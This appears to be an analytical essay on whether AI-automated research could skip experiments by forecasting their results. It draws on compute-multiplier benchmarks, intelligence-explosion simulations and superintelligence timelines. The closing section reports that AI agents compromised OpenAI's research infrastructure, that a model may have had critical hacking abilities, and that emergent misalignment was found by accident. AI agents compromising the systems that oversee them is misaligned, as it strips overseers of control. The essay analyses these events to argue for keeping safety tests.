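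The difference between the two versions depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers can extrapolate accurately from runs a thousandth of full size, they can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute needed for one full-size run. This fixed advantage doesn't change their condition for an intelligence explosion. But if AI researchers learned to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, the number of useful experiments could keep growing on the same chips.

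### TasteVal's compute multiplier

*TasteVal* measures this more directly. Its *compute multiplier* is the compute the best expert attempt needed to reach a score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If it also cut experimental time by a factor of 2.3 in the 70% project, and thought 30 times as fast, the project would go about 3.2 times as fast. Using the ends of the interval instead gives speedups of 1.6 and 5.9 times.

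The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. On this trend, it would take a little over six months to rise from 2.3 to 10, which would save as much time as skipping 90% of the waits. But the models' final scores, measured without regard to compute, have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, so the models have mainly become faster at reaching what a human expert achieved.

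Better foresight probably explains only part of the multiplier's rise, because the multiplier has risen quickly while the models' errors in predicting scores have fallen slowly. A researcher can also save compute by having better ideas or stopping bad runs early. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote numerical predictions and conditions for cancelling a run. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

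Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress that takes experimental judgement, or "taste", as an input. They used parameters set by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators. In 51% of the original simulations, improvements in taste alone were enough to make AI research accelerate repeatedly. With the measured trend, that share rose to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

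Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Their single-chip tasks usually take under ten minutes to score and have a clear measure of success. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The tasks also don't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. They found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' official submissions. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the comparison is fair to both sides but is weak evidence about the ability to invent methods.

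Other features could make the results too low. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, so a company could afford to give the model far more help.

In an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the current figure at roughly 9%. Jaffe and Sherburn argue that better research taste adds a further effect. In their model, this is enough to cross the threshold under most of the settings they consider if AI directs all the research. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress cannot cross the threshold once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

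*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Its simulations include the compute for running AI researchers but not for their experiments, so they can't show whether waiting for results would prevent the acceleration.

### How much automated researchers skip now

Existing systems skip far less than 90%. Across five versions of the agent built by Ko and colleagues, trusting confident forecasts saved 30% to 40% of the time spent running programs. The change in performance on public leaderboards ranged from 0.9 percentile points worse to 4.7 better. In the 70% project, skipping 30% to 40% of the waits would speed up the work by 2.0 to 2.3 times.

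Some of those runs may have been unnecessary. In a separate test, an agent that skipped runs at random finished with a similar score, though the agent guided by confidence used 19% less running time. Zheng and colleagues report a larger benefit. Their agent predicted which programs were worth running and converged on its final solution six times as fast as one that ran them all.

Research gains can be smaller than the gains in forecast accuracy. Wang and colleagues simulated an eight-round project in which a forecaster chose three experiments per round from a growing list. The best improvement the forecaster found was 15.8% larger with 244 records from the same set-up than with no records, and 11.6% larger with records from other set-ups. The forecaster often found good changes even without records, which limited how much better rankings could help.

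At OpenAI, AI has so far coincided with more experiments. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's compute had also grown, so easier coding may explain only part of the increase. People still decide which ideas and results to pursue, and very little of what the coding agents write is high-level planning. These figures therefore don't show how much waiting a fully automated laboratory could avoid.

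### Would past surprise rates carry over?

A takeoff would give forecasters better models and much larger archives of past experiments. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the archives mattered more than the models. Archives helped even when their records came only from other set-ups. When choosing three experiments out of 16, a forecaster with such records lost 52% less of the available gain, on average, than one with no records. An AI laboratory that logged every run could build such an archive quickly.

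But an archive helps less with unfamiliar work. Ko and colleagues trained a forecaster on about 500,000 earlier runs, and it correctly predicted the output of 77.9% of new programs for familiar tasks. On three tasks missing from its training data, accuracy fell to 53.3%. It still beat much larger models that lacked this training, so some of what it learned transferred. A laboratory working 12.5 times as fast would do a year's research in about 29 days, so its archive could become outdated within weeks if it kept changing methods.

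Some effects also appear only in large models. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that learning from human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, though it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for initial training 1.5-fold a year at small scale, but 2.5-fold at the largest. A team that judged ideas only by small runs would miss some of those gains. Adding more small runs to its archive wouldn't correct the error, because they would all share it.

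The easiest improvements may also run out. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, which researchers can't discover again. As the remaining gains shrink, they become harder to distinguish from noise. If the typical improvement halves, researchers need about four times as many repeats to detect it equally reliably. Forecasts would more often be wrong about whether a change helps or hurts, but each mistake would usually do less harm, so decisions might not get much worse.

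The best evidence therefore suggests that variations on familiar recipes surprise experts less often than new methods and larger models do. During a takeoff, routine experiments could become more predictable while the most important ones stayed hard to predict. In that case, the average surprise rate from past logs, which mostly contain small changes to small models, would be a poor guide to the experiments that a fast laboratory most needed to wait for.

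### Surprises about safety

The calculations so far measure mistakes in lost days, but a surprise about a model's safety can do harm that rework can't repair. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release while it tightened its controls. In August, OpenAI added further restrictions after early evidence that one of these models, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI hadn't published forecasts of either event, so outsiders can't tell how unlikely it thought they were.

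The delay did not do much harm. In the week after the August restrictions, the computing devoted to models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed chips went to other models. The larger risk was what the agents might have done if nobody had noticed.

When missing a problem could do great harm, skipping a test makes sense only if a surprise is very unlikely. If missing a problem would do as much harm as losing 10,000 days, skipping a two-day safety test makes sense only if the chance of a decision-changing surprise is below 0.02%. Showing that the rate is so low would take about 15,000 audits without a surprise. An archive of ordinary training results would not help much, because a forecaster can predict a model's loss accurately without knowing whether the model will attack another computer.

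Researchers could keep the safety tests and still get most of the speed-up. Suppose these tests account for 5 of the 70 percentage points of waiting in the original project. If researchers run all of them and skip 90% of the other waits, the project takes 12.5% of its original time, which makes it eight times as fast. But other experiments can also reveal dangerous surprises. Betley and Evans's team found emergent misalignment by accident, in an experiment that a team looking only for better performance might have skipped.
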